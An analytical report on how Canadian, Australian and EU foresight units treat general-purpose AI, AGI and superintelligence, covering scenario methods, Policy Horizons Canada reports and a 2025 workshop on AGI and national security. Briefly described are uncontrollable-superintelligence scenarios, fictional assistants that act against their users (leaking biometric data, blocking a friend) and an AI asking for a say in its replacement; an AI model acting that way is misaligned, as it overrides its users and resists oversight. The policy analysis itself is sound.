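# Government foresight on general-purpose AI in Canada, Australia and the European Union

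## What government foresight units do and what they mean by general AI

Governments use "foresight" to mean exploring several possible futures in a structured way to inform present decisions, without predicting which will happen. A foresight unit is a small team inside government that does this for the rest of the civil service. Its staff look for early signs of change, interview experts, describe how the world might look in ten or twenty years, and ask officials whether their plans would still work in those futures. These units study subjects as varied as ageing, climate, housing and war. Since 2023, units in Canada, Australia and the European Union, and bodies that work with them, have also written about artificial intelligence (AI), and a few have considered AI that would match or surpass people at most intellectual work. Foresight methods are awkward to apply to AI because a large scenario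 project can take more than two years, and the technology may change considerably before the project ends.

### The units and where they sit

Canada has a dedicated foresight unit, Policy Horizons Canada. According to its *About Us* page, the unit reports to the minister of Employment and Social Development Canada through the deputy minister, the civil servant who heads that department. A steering committee made up mostly of deputy ministers oversees the work, and its co-chair is a senior official of the Privy Council Office, the department that serves the prime minister and cabinet. The unit therefore has readers near the top of government but sits outside the central offices. Sustainable Governance Indicators, a project that compares how countries are run, reports that the unit was founded in 1997 under the Privy Council Office, and that neither that office nor the Prime Minister's Office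 has an official planning unit for medium- and long-term scenarios. The unit's annual budget is small, put at $3.8 million by the Western Standard, a regional news outlet relaying Blacklock's Reporter. Besides writing reports, the unit is responsible for "building foresight literacy" across the public service (Policy Horizons Canada, 2024). Its *Policy Horizons work* page lists AI as one of four current areas of study.

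Australia's nearest equivalent is a legal duty. The *Public Service Amendment Act 2024* requires the Secretaries Board, the committee of department heads, to commission at least one "long-term insights report" each financial year. The report must offer impartial analysis of medium- and long-term trends, risks and opportunities. The Act also requires provision for public consultation, and the responsible minister must table the report in both houses of Parliament within 15 sitting days of receiving it. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet writes the reports. The public service piloted the format in 2023 with a report on AI in public services. The department's later topics have been human services and, according to its *Long-term Insights Briefings* page, the future of government service delivery.

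CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, works at more of a distance from ministers. Once a decade it publishes an outlook on "megatrends", large shifts that unfold over many years. *Australia's science agency identifies seven megatrends* (2022) describes the latest outlook, which extends to 2042. CSIRO also runs an advisory business, CSIRO Futures, whose clients include listed companies and all levels of government.

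The EU has several foresight bodies with overlapping tasks. ESPAS, the European Strategy and Policy Analysis System, is a network of nine EU institutions and bodies that write a joint report on global trends. In *Choosing Europe's future*, Noonan (2024) traces ESPAS to the aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis and describes its aim as building a common understanding of global challenges, raising strategic questions instead of making recommendations. The Joint Research Centre is the European Commission's science and knowledge service, and its EU Policy Lab builds scenarios and runs workshops for other departments. The Commission's department for research and innovation has its own foresight service, which commissions papers and scenarios from outside experts to inform EU research policy.

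### Why the reports disown official status

Almost everything these bodies publish carries a disclaimer. Policy Horizons Canada's *Disruptions on the Horizon* (2024) describes its futures as "neither a forecast nor a commentary on current policies" and states that its content does not necessarily represent the views of the Government of Canada. The Joint Research Centre includes a similar disclaimer about the Commission's views. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Long-term insights report* page states more bluntly that such reports "are not government policy" but evidence for later decisions.

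The likely reason is that officials cannot explore an unwelcome future if every sentence commits a minister to a position. One of the 35 possible disruptions in the Canadian report is a civil war in the United States, which no Canadian government could put forward as its official view of an ally. However, Policy Horizons Canada does not publish commentary on the government's policy decisions, so it can describe a future in which things go badly but cannot judge the policy that led there.

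A passage in a foresight report is evidence of what a group of officials thought worth considering, but not a reliable guide to what the government believes or intends. A government or the European Commission sets out its intentions in an official strategy, a document it adopts that commits it to aims, spending or rules.

### How a scenario set comes about

Much of this work consists of scenarios. A scenario is an internally consistent description of one possible future, without a probability unless its authors state one. Units usually publish scenarios in sets, often of four. The most explicit manual is British, the Government Office for Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), but the Canadian and EU methods are much the same.

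Foresight work starts with horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change that may matter to policy later. A town council replacing its secondary school with a building that will stand for fifty years, for example, might notice fewer births at the local hospital, a plan for a large housing estate, more families teaching their children at home with online courses, and a nearby district where pupils attend three days a week. This stage is long in a national study. Policy Horizons Canada's *An Overview of the Horizons Foresight Method* (2018) allows two to twelve months for a project, half of it for scanning and interviews, and in a major study the team interviews hundreds of people. Before they scan, the Canadian analysts also write down the prevailing assumptions about the topic so that they can test them at the end.

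Next, the team sorts its findings by importance and uncertainty. It includes important but practically certain factors, such as the need for a safe building, in every story and drops those that are uncertain but unimportant. Factors that are both important and uncertain are the critical uncertainties. The British manual recommends at least ten, each expressed as a line between two opposite outcomes.

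Then the arithmetic becomes a problem. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, and nobody can plan for a thousand futures. The common remedy is a two-by-two matrix. The team chooses two uncertainties that matter a great deal and do not depend on each other, lets them cross, and gets four futures. For the school these might be the number of children and the place where teaching happens:

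| | Most teaching stays in the building | Most teaching moves online |
|---|---|---|
| **More children** | *Full corridors*: every classroom is in use and the town needs more | *The hub*: many pupils come in turns, for laboratories, sport and exams |
| **Fewer children** | *Empty wings*: half the rooms stand unused and heating them eats the budget | *One bus*: the few remaining pupils share a site with the next town |

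A matrix is clear because it leaves out most of the uncertainties, but there are other ways to narrow down the thousand possibilities. In morphological analysis, the team compares the outcomes in pairs on a grid, strikes out pairs that could not occur together, and builds stories from the combinations whose outcomes affect one another in the most interesting ways. The Joint Research Centre's *Reference Foresight Scenarios of the Global Standing of the European Union* (2023) used a bottom-up method. Officials from 20 Commission services drew cards that each described a possible development, joined them into 22 very short stories, and grouped those into four scenarios, which outside experts then checked. Including revisions, the project took two and a half years and involved more than 100 experts. This method gives richer stories than a matrix but makes it harder for an outsider to see which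 possibilities were left out and why.

Whichever method a unit uses, it then has to write its scenarios as stories. British advice is to set them at least five and preferably ten to twenty years ahead, to avoid names that make the writers' preferred scenario sound better than the others, and to include details of daily life that help officials imagine working in that future.

The last step is to draw implications, often with a stress test, which checks whether a policy would still work in each scenario. A large conventional school does well in *Full corridors* and badly in the other three futures. A smaller building on a site with room to extend costs more if the children come, but it is tolerable in all four. The main attraction of the method is that the council can reach this conclusion without deciding which future is most likely.

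### What a scenario can be faulted for

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or how likely it is, that somebody can later score. "The school will have 900 pupils in 2036" is a forecast, and so is "there is a 70% chance that pupil numbers will fall". The Brier score, a common score for forecasts that give a probability, is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who said 70% gets 0.09 if pupil numbers fall and 0.49 if they do not, and a lower average over many questions is better. A scenario without a probability cannot be scored this way.

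Each tool has a weakness. The Government Office for Science points out that most forecasting models project past trends forward and assume the system will keep working the same way, so they become less reliable over long periods as the system changes. Forecasts from human judgement need not rest on past trends, but they can still be wrong or badly calibrated. Scenarios don't predict what will happen, so a sceptic may fairly complain that they can't be proved wrong.

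In practice, people confuse foresight with forecasting. The Western Standard wrote of Policy Horizons Canada's "grim predictions" and "bleak forecasts", which is the reading the disclaimers are meant to prevent. The unit has blurred the distinction too. For its 2024 report, around 500 people rated how likely each disruption was on a scale from 1 to 5 and estimated when it might occur. The ratings are not probabilities and can't be scored as such, but an estimated date is a kind of forecast, despite the disclaimer.

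Scenarios can still be criticised. A story can contradict itself, or the four stories can differ only in tone. The most serious fault is for the set to leave out a possibility that matters. Suppose that in the school's sixth year a new rail line brings the next city's half-empty schools within fifteen minutes, and most families choose those. In all four scenarios, the council had assumed that the town's children would keep attending the town's school. The flexible building passed every stress test, but it is still a mistake. If *One bus* never comes true, though, the council has lost nothing by thinking about it. The Joint Research Centre asks policymakers to use its four scenarios as a set, and they should be judged as a set too.

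No four scenarios can cover everything, and hindsight will always find a gap. It is fair to criticize a report for omitting a possibility only if informed people were already discussing it at the time and including it would have changed the advice. AI that matches people at most cognitive work meets both conditions for any report of the past few years, since OpenAI and other leading developers had by then openly made it their goal.

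Foresight practitioners know how such gaps arise. Policy Horizons Canada warned in its description of the method that organisations concentrate on the future they expect and often ignore developments of low or unknown probability, because analysts regard these as problems for later or as somebody else's mandate. In 2024 it added that people sometimes judge high-impact disruptions improbable because they are too hard to imagine. The Government Office for Science tells workshop leaders to steer groups away from overly utopian or dystopian pictures, but also to consider some extreme outcomes. A group that remembers only the first part of this advice will probably leave out the most capable AI, because people tend to picture it in both utopian and dystopian terms.

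### General-purpose AI, AGI and ASI

General-purpose AI can do many different kinds of task, though not necessarily all of them as well as people can. Today's large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, are examples. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2025) uses the term in this sense for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in 2023. Policy Horizons Canada's *AI agents could act as a personal assistant with minimal guidance* (2025) describes a "general-purpose AI agent" as a personal assistant that carries out multi-step tasks for its user around the clock. Such an assistant would be useful and perhaps disruptive, but the description does not require it to be as capable as a person.

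Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, must meet a much higher standard. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, gives the usual definition as a system that can match or exceed humans "across the full range of cognitive tasks". Other definitions require only most such tasks. A system that outdoes specialists in mathematics and programming but cannot run a small office for a month might meet these looser definitions but would not meet the usual one. Many definitions also leave open whether the comparison is with an average person or the best expert, which affects what counts as AGI. In what follows, AGI means AI that matches or exceeds humans at most or all cognitive tasks, with a report's own wording given wherever it differs.

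Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans across most or all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed threshold for "far exceeds". Breadth matters as much as level of ability. A chess program that beats every human player is still neither AGI nor ASI, because it can only play chess.

These distinctions change the policy questions. With general-purpose AI, a labour ministry may ask which tasks will shift and who needs retraining. With AGI, it has to ask what work people can still do better or more cheaply. With ASI, controllability (how reliably people can make an AI system act as they intend) is much harder to take for granted, because the people in charge may no longer be able to follow what the system is doing.

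An author who writes "AI" could mean any of these. The 2025 report from Policy Horizons Canada uses the definition from the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation: a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Both a spam filter and a superintelligence would fit this definition. Writers who start from it can discuss at length where people use AI without deciding how capable it becomes.

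Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) is the clearest case. AI is everywhere in its four scenarios. It monitors schoolchildren's fidgeting, rejects a tenant's application, ends a date on a man's behalf and acts as a third partner in a marriage. Yet the terms AGI and superintelligence do not appear. The scenarios differ mainly in where AI has spread and how people live with it. Even in the one about work, most jobs are not entirely automated, staff spend their evenings correcting the system's errors, and a firm tries to rehire the people it dismissed. A department could use these stories to stress-test its privacy or employment rules against AI that is intrusive, persuasive or unreliable, but not to find out what happens to a rule that relies on a human reviewer once AI has better judgement than the reviewer.

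## Policy Horizons Canada: the 2024 disruptions survey and the AI reports of 2025 and 2026

Policy Horizons Canada has written about AI in three stages. In 2024 it surveyed about 500 people, who rated AI against 34 other possible disruptions. In February 2025 it published ten short essays, which it calls insights, on how AI might develop, and it later added more. In February 2026 it condensed the insights into four scenarios. With each stage, the reports describe AI spreading further into daily life, but none of the main reports describes AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

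### The 2024 survey

For *Disruptions on the Horizon*, Policy Horizons Canada collected 35 events and conditions that could significantly affect Canadian society. Its staff drew them from published literature, interviews with experts, conversations with policy makers and workshops with foresight practitioners. They described each one in the present tense, as if it had already come about. Around 500 people inside and outside the federal government then filled in a survey. They scored the disruptions from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for impact, and estimated how many years away each one was. For some disruptions they also marked which others it would make more likely. These ten had the highest combined scores:

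| Overall place | Disruption | Years away | Place for likelihood | Place for impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People cannot tell what is true and what is not | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | Biodiversity is lost and ecosystems collapse | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Emergency response is overwhelmed | 6 | 7 | 5 |
| 4 | Cyberattacks disable critical infrastructure | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| 5 | Billionaires run the world | 5 | 5 | below 10 |
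| 6 | Artificial intelligence runs wild | 6 | 10 | below 10 |
| 7 | Vital natural resources are scarce | 8 | below 10 | 10 |
| 8 | Downward social mobility is the norm | 5 | 6 | below 10 |
| 9 | Healthcare systems collapse | 6 | below 10 | 3 |
| 10 | Democratic systems break down | 6 | below 10 | 9 |

AI came sixth because respondents thought it fairly likely and fairly serious, but did not rate it near the top for either. World war ranked first for impact but did not make the overall list because respondents thought it less likely. The six-year estimate points to 2030. Only the web version of the report includes the statement that these futures are not forecasts, while the PDF has a shorter disclaimer.

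Under the title "Artificial intelligence runs wild", Policy Horizons Canada describes a situation in which AI develops rapidly and people use it everywhere, society cannot keep up, and few people understand where it is being used. Competing companies and countries might cut corners, and regulators might fall behind. Developers might train their models on private or copyrighted material, biased systems might deepen inequality, and undetectable fakes might set groups against one another. Data centres would need a great deal of electricity and water. The title suggests a machine that has escaped its makers, but only one sentence of the description comes close to that. In that sentence, AI "exploits vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure" and puts basic needs at risk, though Policy Horizons Canada does not specify whether a person is directing the attack.

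The entry does not specify how capable the AI is, and it does not mention jobs or a system that its operators cannot correct or switch off. Its low ranking for impact is therefore little evidence of how the 500 respondents would have rated AGI, since they were not asked about it under this heading. They rated a fast-spreading technology with weak rules as less serious than a world war, which is not surprising.

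The published map of results also shows only averages. If half the respondents had rated AI's impact 5 and the other half 1, the average would have been 3, the same as if everyone had chosen 3. Because informed people disagreed sharply about AI in 2024, the spread of their answers would have been at least as useful as the mean.

Respondents may have worried about AI more than its sixth place suggests, because it also appears in other entries. The top disruption, only three years away, is partly about AI-generated content that makes it nearly impossible to know what is real. The unit's analysts also picked out eight "underanticipated" disruptions that they thought deserved more attention than the scores implied. None of these concerns AI itself, and they include antibiotic resistance, uninsurable property and a civil war in the United States.

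### The ten insights of 2025

*Foresight on AI: Policy Considerations* was the first product of an interdepartmental project on the future of AI, according to Policy Horizons Canada's catalogue record, and emphasized developments "beyond the horizon". The team reviewed the literature, talked to officials and held long conversations with AI experts. The acknowledgements name 38 of these experts and mention others who preferred anonymity. Many of those named work on law, privacy, ethics or the social effects of technology. Two of them, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, are prominent critics of inflated claims about AI. The list shows no affiliations with OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, although some of the anonymous experts may have had one.

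Each insight starts with the situation today, moves on to possible futures and ends with implications for policy. The first is about the internet, which advertising largely pays for. If AI agents fetch information for their users, fewer people will see the advertisements, and websites may have to charge for access or sell data. In another insight, about trust, Policy Horizons Canada cites polls in which Canadians' trust in AI fell between 2018 and 2024 while the share who used it rose from 25% to 30% in one year. The unit suggests that one spectacular failure could set back a whole industry, as the Fukushima accident set back nuclear power.

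Two insights concern the limits of the technology. The first is that bias "could remain forever", partly because the training data is biased and partly because people disagree about what is fair. In one audit of two AI hiring tools, the personality a tool attributed to an applicant changed with the CV's file format. The second is that predicting individual behaviour "may not work". The unit's main example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which a tax authority's system wrongly identified tens of thousands of families as owing large debts. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The second insight relies heavily on a paper that Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote.

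Four more insights concern AI in private life. Manufacturers may build AI into so many products that people cannot opt out, and the data those products collect may erode what privacy remains. When the Mozilla Foundation examined 25 car brands in 2023, every one collected personal data that the car did not need to run. Children may grow up with a "data shadow" that begins before birth, when parents order genetic tests, and later affects their access to jobs or insurance. AI may also come between friends, partners and relatives, or replace them.

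Most of these futures extend an already documented harm. That grounds them in evidence, but it also skews the report toward known problems. Policy Horizons Canada observes on the cover that the pace of advance is accelerating, but it devotes full insights to the possibilities that AI stays biased and stays bad at predicting people, and none to the possibility that it becomes much better at most things.

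The report was also somewhat out of date when it was published in 2025. It says GPT-4 Turbo is "currently" considered the most powerful general-purpose AI, but the endnote shows that the team checked this on 19 February 2024, a year before publication. OpenAI had since released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. A section on the future includes an estimate of how many connected devices there might be by 2025.

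### Attackers and small models

Of the ten insights, those on security and small models are the most relevant to advanced AI. In the security insight, Policy Horizons Canada argues that AI makes attacks easier to carry out, since a person with little programming skill can use it to write malicious software. Openly available models were only marginally less capable than the best commercial one, and a general-purpose model is as useful for harmful tasks as for any other. Groups outside government may therefore gain abilities that only states used to have, and may use them sooner because no law or ethical code holds them back.

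The unit's examples include tracking police and soldiers through public data, malware that rewrites itself to evade detection, and swarms of cheap drones that overwhelm air defences. AI might also make it easier to 3D-print parts for nuclear weapons. The insight does not mention biological weapons, which were already a leading concern among people who study AI misuse. The implications are mostly about institutions. Security agencies may adapt too slowly, the public may lose trust in them, and private AI companies may become the main players in cybersecurity and intelligence.

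The insight on small models is about who can run AI and on what devices. Developers can compress a large model into a small one that keeps most of its performance. Phi-3, which Microsoft released in early 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters, the values adjusted in training. It performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 from late 2022, which had 175 billion, or 46 times as many. Policy Horizons Canada imagines thousands of such models on phones and tiny computers, some made by amateurs or criminals and some without safety measures. Owners could keep their data on their own devices, and small firms could adapt a model to their needs. But rules that cover only large models might not work, and the authorities might not know who is running which models.

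The two insights are more worrying when combined, which the unit does not do. If GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 are any guide, an ability that needs a data centre may reach a laptop about a year and a half later. That is only one example, and other abilities could take longer. Even so, a government that is relaxed about a dangerous ability because only three or four companies have it may have little time before many others do. The argument does not depend on AGI, although it becomes more serious as the largest models become more capable.

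### AGI, extinction and loss of control in the 2025 text

The term "artificial general intelligence" appears once in the report's 61 pages, in an endnote, as part of the title of a 2020 McKinsey article. Policy Horizons Canada cites the article to support a remark about robots, that giving AI a body "may represent a path toward developing more advanced AI". The article was about AGI, but Policy Horizons Canada wrote "more advanced AI" instead.

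"Extinction" appears once in the main text, in the insight on trust, where the unit suggests that mistrust could come from "narratives that describe AI as an extinction-level threat" as well as from AI's association with inequality. The word appears again in the endnote to that sentence, in the title of a *Time* article about a state-funded report that had reached this conclusion. "Loss of control" does not appear. The unit uses "control" for such things as parents' control over their children's phones or the authorities' control over small models in other people's hands. It considers whether governments can control the people who use AI, but leaves out those people's ability to control the AI itself.

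A word count is weak evidence by itself, since a writer can describe AGI without naming it. The sentence about extinction is stronger evidence, because it shows that the analysts knew of a government-funded study that treated AI as a threat to human survival. They mentioned the idea only as something that might make the public less willing to use AI. A foresight team could have asked what would follow if the study were right, without taking a view on how likely that was.

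### The second ten insights

Policy Horizons Canada says the 2026 report "synthesizes 20 insights" from *Foresight on AI: Policy Considerations*. The original edition of *Foresight on AI* contains ten insights. The unit issued others as separate short documents that continue the numbering, including Insight 11 on energy, Insight 13 on AI agents and Insight 15 on neurotechnology.

Insight 11, *AI could delay the green transition* (Policy Horizons Canada, 2025), covers AI's energy use. A data centre can use 10 to 50 times as much energy per unit of floor space as an ordinary office building, and Google's emissions rose by 48% between 2019 and 2023, largely because of AI. Canada's cool climate and plentiful hydroelectric power attract data centres, but Quebec could run short of electricity as early as 2027. Even with more efficient chips, total energy consumption may rise, because companies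 may build AI into many more devices if it becomes cheaper.

Policy Horizons Canada's *AI and neurotechnology* (2025) covers devices that connect directly to the nervous system, either to read its electrical signals or to change them by stimulation. Surgeons have to implant the more capable ones. Policy Horizons expects advances in health alongside serious privacy problems.

Insight 13 is the most ambitious of the three. Policy Horizons Canada defines an AI agent as a program that accepts a goal in ordinary language and sets its own subtasks to reach it. At first, an agent might book a dinner or fill in a form for a child's daycare. A more sophisticated one might write reports and deal with clients, "potentially automating entire roles". Beyond that, agents might handle a firm's marketing, accounts, suppliers, taxes and legal compliance, until they run the business alone and the owner only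 collects the profits.

The risks grow as agents become more autonomous. An agent might order bandages when it should have called an ambulance. A drug dealer might hide behind a chain of "shell agents", much as people now hide behind shell companies. A system that can manage a whole business without help is closer to AGI than anything in the original ten insights or the scenarios that followed. However, the unit does not call any of this AGI, and an agent could run a simple online shop while failing at much else.

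### Four scenarios for 2035

The same seven people wrote the 2025 report and *Scenarios for an AI-enabled World*. An endnote to the energy insight shows that they were already gathering sources in December 2023, so the project took more than two years, over twice the maximum length in the unit's description of its method. Policy Horizons Canada does not name any critical uncertainties or explain how the insights became four scenarios. The scenarios are short lists of developments, illustrated with invented objects such as comics, letters, signs and screenshots. Two of the objects have dates, both in early 2035.

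**AI everywhere all at once** describes a future in which AI is in homes, schools, streets and workplaces and constantly makes decisions about the people there. In one example, a parent logs in to a school dashboard and learns that her eleven-year-old son fidgets 32.7% more than his classmates and has just spent 14 minutes in the bathroom. More than 20 cameras and sensors monitor each classroom and its desks. The school has sent her 463 messages, and the system offers an appointment with an AI parenting counsellor. In another, set in a Toronto railway station on 19 February 2035, a traveller's glasses label the strangers around her as friendly or confused and warn her that she is entering an area of heavy data collection.

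Much of this comes from the insights on privacy, children, smart products, energy and neurotechnology. Policy Horizons Canada says that a data breach could then expose people's thoughts as well as their addresses, and that privacy could become a subscription many people cannot afford. An agent might also quietly favour the company that made it over its user. People without a good agent might struggle to use public services.

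In **Wired for connection**, people shop, make appointments and conduct friendships through AI agents, and some fall in love with them. In one story, Mika tells her wife, Robin, after their honeymoon that she has been in a relationship with an AI called Ava for three years. A counsellor helps the three of them draw up a relationship contract. Robin later wonders about replacing Ava with a newer model, and Ava asks whether she gets a say. In another, Daphne approaches a man in a bar without having her agent introduce her. He leaves for the restroom, and his agent sends her a rejection that criticises her for not using AI to improve herself.

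The policy implications include both risks and benefits. Marriage rates and social skills could decline, but an agent could also help people who face a language barrier or find social situations difficult. It might warn its user about an abusive partner, but other people could learn to exploit the trust that users place in their agents. Policy Horizons Canada also raises the question of power, because a company whose product is somebody's closest confidant can influence that person more than family or friends can. The list of implications does not return to Ava's question of whether an AI has interests of its own.

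**Algorithms in the shadows.** AI is just as common here but unreliable, and nobody seems to be responsible when it goes wrong. Twenty-two landlords instantly turn down a woman with good credit because their shared system wrongly treats her brother's evening visits and her son's toys as signs of undeclared tenants. The landlords' screen has an "Override" button. A sign in a forest asks hikers not to rely on AI if they meet a bear, because several people have been hurt following its advice. In a letter dated 14 January 2035, an insurer offers a customer $8,634.74 because a discriminatory system overcharged him. The company used such systems from 2025 to 2033.

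Policy Horizons Canada suggests that the savings from AI could be lost to complaints, lawsuits and compensation, and that organisations might keep a bad system because they have already paid for it. One disaster could do to AI what Chernobyl did to nuclear energy. Two of the comics in this scenario also come closer to addressing the problem of controllability than anything in the 2025 report. In one, a father asks his assistant to order a pizza and find a coupon, and the assistant hands over the family's biometric data to get it. In the other, a student complains about a friend, and her phone blocks the friend for two weeks to protect the student's mental health. In both cases the AI works as designed but does something its user never wanted. These examples have low stakes, a pizza and a birthday party, and the unit does not consider the same fault in a system that manages a company or a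 power grid.

In **Automation's ripples and riptides**, AI disrupts work unevenly as firms adopt it, abandon it and adopt it again. A manager has to ask Makenna, a laid-off employee, to come back because the new system is a mess, but AI has made her own business viable, and she declines. A faulty software update from one supplier shuts down more than a million robots worldwide, at a possible cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. None of the original ten insights is mainly about jobs, so this scenario probably draws heavily on later ones such as Insight 13.

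Policy Horizons Canada expects constant retraining, more jobs that consist of checking AI's work, and whole sectors that depend on a few AI companies. It also doubts that AI will fix Canada's weak productivity, because an AI whose outputs a person must review is "only as fast as its human reviewers". If a system drafts a decision in one minute and an official takes ten minutes to check it, the official can clear six cases an hour, and faster drafting does not change that. To clear more, the office can hire more reviewers, check less carefully or stop checking. The scenario mostly shows exhausted reviewers, but a manager under pressure might prefer to stop checking, especially once reviewers rarely find mistakes.

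### How capable the AI is

The AI in these scenarios holds conversations, shops, negotiates, assigns work to teams and runs robots that move about in public. It takes over more and more of the cognitive and creative work that people used to enjoy. But most jobs are not fully automated, so the scenarios depict general-purpose AI in wide use rather than AGI.

All four scenarios assume roughly this level of capability, though the unit never states the assumption. They do differ in how reliable AI is, and a department could learn something by comparing the smooth running of the first with the blunders of the third. But they hardly differ in the most that AI can do, and a country could have school dashboards, AI spouses, unfair landlords and tired reviewers all at once. The scenarios are therefore closer to four views of one future than to four alternatives. This makes them less useful for a stress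 test, because a policy that copes with all four would have been tested against only one level of capability.

The scenarios are also narrower than the material they draw on. They omit the business that runs itself, from Insight 13, and instead describe a firm that begs its former staff to return and an entrepreneur who uses AI to build her own company. Both are plausible, but a fourth scenario about automation could also have included the more extreme case.

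### The everyday focus

There is a good case for writing about AI in this way. Officials work in departments with particular laws and budgets, and a story about a landlord or an insurer shows them where their own rules would fail. An insurance supervisor can read the letter from 2035 and ask why nobody caught a discriminatory system in eight years. The same official would find a scenario about superintelligence much harder to use, because no single department is responsible for it and it is not obvious what she should do about it.

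The everyday harms are also real whether or not AGI arrives. The Dutch families suffered from a system far weaker than today's. Some outside writers on AI policy share these priorities. *Think Twice*, a guide for citizens from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank, lists risks including workplace surveillance, worse jobs, the energy demands of data centres and financial speculation on unproven productivity gains, with large-scale job losses as a longer-term risk. Its list overlaps a good deal with those in the foresight reports, though the guide is not a comment on them.

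Little commentary on the reports themselves has been published. The Open Scholarship Policy Observatory's *AI Safety, Cybersecurity, and Open Scholarship* calls the 2025 report "much-anticipated" and discusses it alongside the International AI Safety Report to draw out what such documents imply for safety and cybersecurity. This is a small sign that some readers wanted more from the report than consumer protection.

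The main argument against the everyday focus is that it falls short of the unit's own aims. Policy Horizons Canada wanted the scenarios to explore "future possible capabilities of AI", and it invites readers to ask which assumptions about AI they should challenge before basing decisions on them. The most important assumption is about how capable AI will become, and the scenarios don't help readers challenge it.

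Considering a more capable AI would have changed the advice. The unit expects employers to value critical thinking because more people will be checking what AI produces. This expectation is sensible while people are better than AI at spotting mistakes. If AI becomes better at it, a government that has retrained thousands of people as checkers will have prepared them for work that employers no longer need. The expectation that human review will limit productivity would also be wrong in that case.

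The unit may have left AGI to others in government. It presents both reports as complements to other work on AI across the Government of Canada, and its staff helped facilitate a Privy Council Office workshop on AGI and national security in 2025. That division of labour would be reasonable, but someone who reads only the four scenarios would not know about it. If the unit had added one sentence on the level of AI the scenarios assume, an employment or privacy official would have known which questions to take elsewhere. A single scenario in which people no longer need to check the AI's work would have been better. It could have been just as concrete as the others, with the same landlord, insurer and school.

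## The Privy Council Office workshop on AGI and national security, 2025

The Privy Council Office was worried about sudden jumps in AI ability two years before it co-hosted a workshop on the subject. In May 2023 its Intelligence Assessment Secretariat wrote a two-page *AI Risk Inventory* after consulting academics, companies, other departments and partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Canada, the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. The document was unclassified but marked "for official use only", and it became public through the Foreign Interference Commission (2024), an inquiry into foreign meddling in Canadian democracy.

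The secretariat called the future of AI highly uncertain and warned of "unexpected and unintended leaps in capability" that would lead to "moments of strategic surprise". It noted that developers did not fully understand their own systems, that nobody could yet test them reliably, and that governments were falling behind and would stay behind. It thought states, extremists and criminals would almost certainly use AI for surveillance, weapons, cyberattacks, disinformation and war. Some of its judgements were cautious, such as that AI might not help an attacker overcome every barrier to making a chemical or biological weapon. The warning about leaps is brief, has no date or probability, and does not mention AGI.

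In public, the office described the risks of AI more narrowly. The Privy Council Office's *Question Period Note* (2023), which prepared Prime Minister Justin Trudeau for questions in Parliament, mentions in its background notes an open letter in which technology executives and Canadian researchers warned of human extinction. The suggested answer refers to discrimination and "broader potential impacts on society" but not to extinction, and it urges Parliament to pass the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act.

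### Who said what in Ottawa

On 26 March 2025, the Privy Council Office and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa for about 30 people, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and people from the AI industry. The workshop followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not reveal who said it. Duncan Cass-Beggs, who used to run strategic foresight at the OECD, and Matthew da Mota wrote the workshop report, which CIGI published in 2026.

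*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, combines three kinds of material. The executive summary contains messages they drew from the workshop discussion and other literature. The main part presents scenarios adapted from a background paper that participants received beforehand. Only the appendix describes what participants said at the workshop. Participants could comment on a draft, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota state that the final text does not necessarily reflect the participants' views or those of their organisations.

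The main part also differs from what participants read. It cites work from as late as February 2026, and the starting point for the scenario in which AI stops improving is now the AI of 2026, although two tables still give 2025.

According to the executive summary, the workshop's "overarching finding" was that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or ASI within five years. The appendix partly supports this, listing urgent preparation for a full range of scenarios among its priorities. But it records no vote and no estimate of when AGI might arrive. The organisers also gave participants the scenarios to discuss, so a lively discussion of rogue superintelligence does not show that any of them expected it.

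### From 30 combinations to five scenarios

Policy Horizons Canada did not explain how it arrived at its scenarios, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota set out their method in enough detail for an outsider to check it. They start with the pace of AI development and describe five trajectories to 2030:

| Trajectory | AI in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Stall | Barely more capable than today |
| Plateau | Better than people at many tasks, but held up on some abilities it would need for the rest |
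| Fast | Much more capable, and on course to surpass people at everything within years or decades |
| Accelerating | AGI |
| Exponential | ASI |

They set a high standard for AGI, requiring it to perform like a human expert at any task someone can do at a computer.

The second variable is controllability, simplified to high or low. High controllability has its own dangers, because people adopt reliable systems more widely, criminals can rely on them too, and many obedient systems can still interact badly. The third variable is the number of developers at the frontier: many, a few close rivals (the "bipolar" case), or one with an unassailable lead. Open models, stolen models and easy access to chips would keep the number high. One developer might pull ahead by automating AI research, by sabotaging its rivals, or because a government merged its country's AI companies.

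Five trajectories, two levels of controllability and three patterns of developers give 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. The authors' choices reduce them as follows, if applied one at a time:

| Choice | Combinations left | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat plateau and fast as one | 24 | Unless governments enforced a plateau, nobody could be sure that a breakthrough would not end it |
| Skip accelerating (AGI) | 18 | AGI would probably lead to ASI almost at once |
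| Drop uncontrollable AI below the level of AGI | 12 | Weaker AI is easier to control, and controllable AI spreads further, which creates more misuse and dependence |
| Assume many developers in both futures without AGI | 8 | No separate reason given |
| Ask only whether controllable ASI has one owner or several | 7 | Any group of rivals, large or small, could come into conflict |
| Treat all uncontrollable ASI as one case | 5 | People lose control however many systems there are |

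The authors also chose to concentrate on extreme futures, because these are harder to handle and governments usually neglect them. Three of the five scenarios therefore involve ASI by 2030, but that proportion does not reflect how likely the authors think ASI is.

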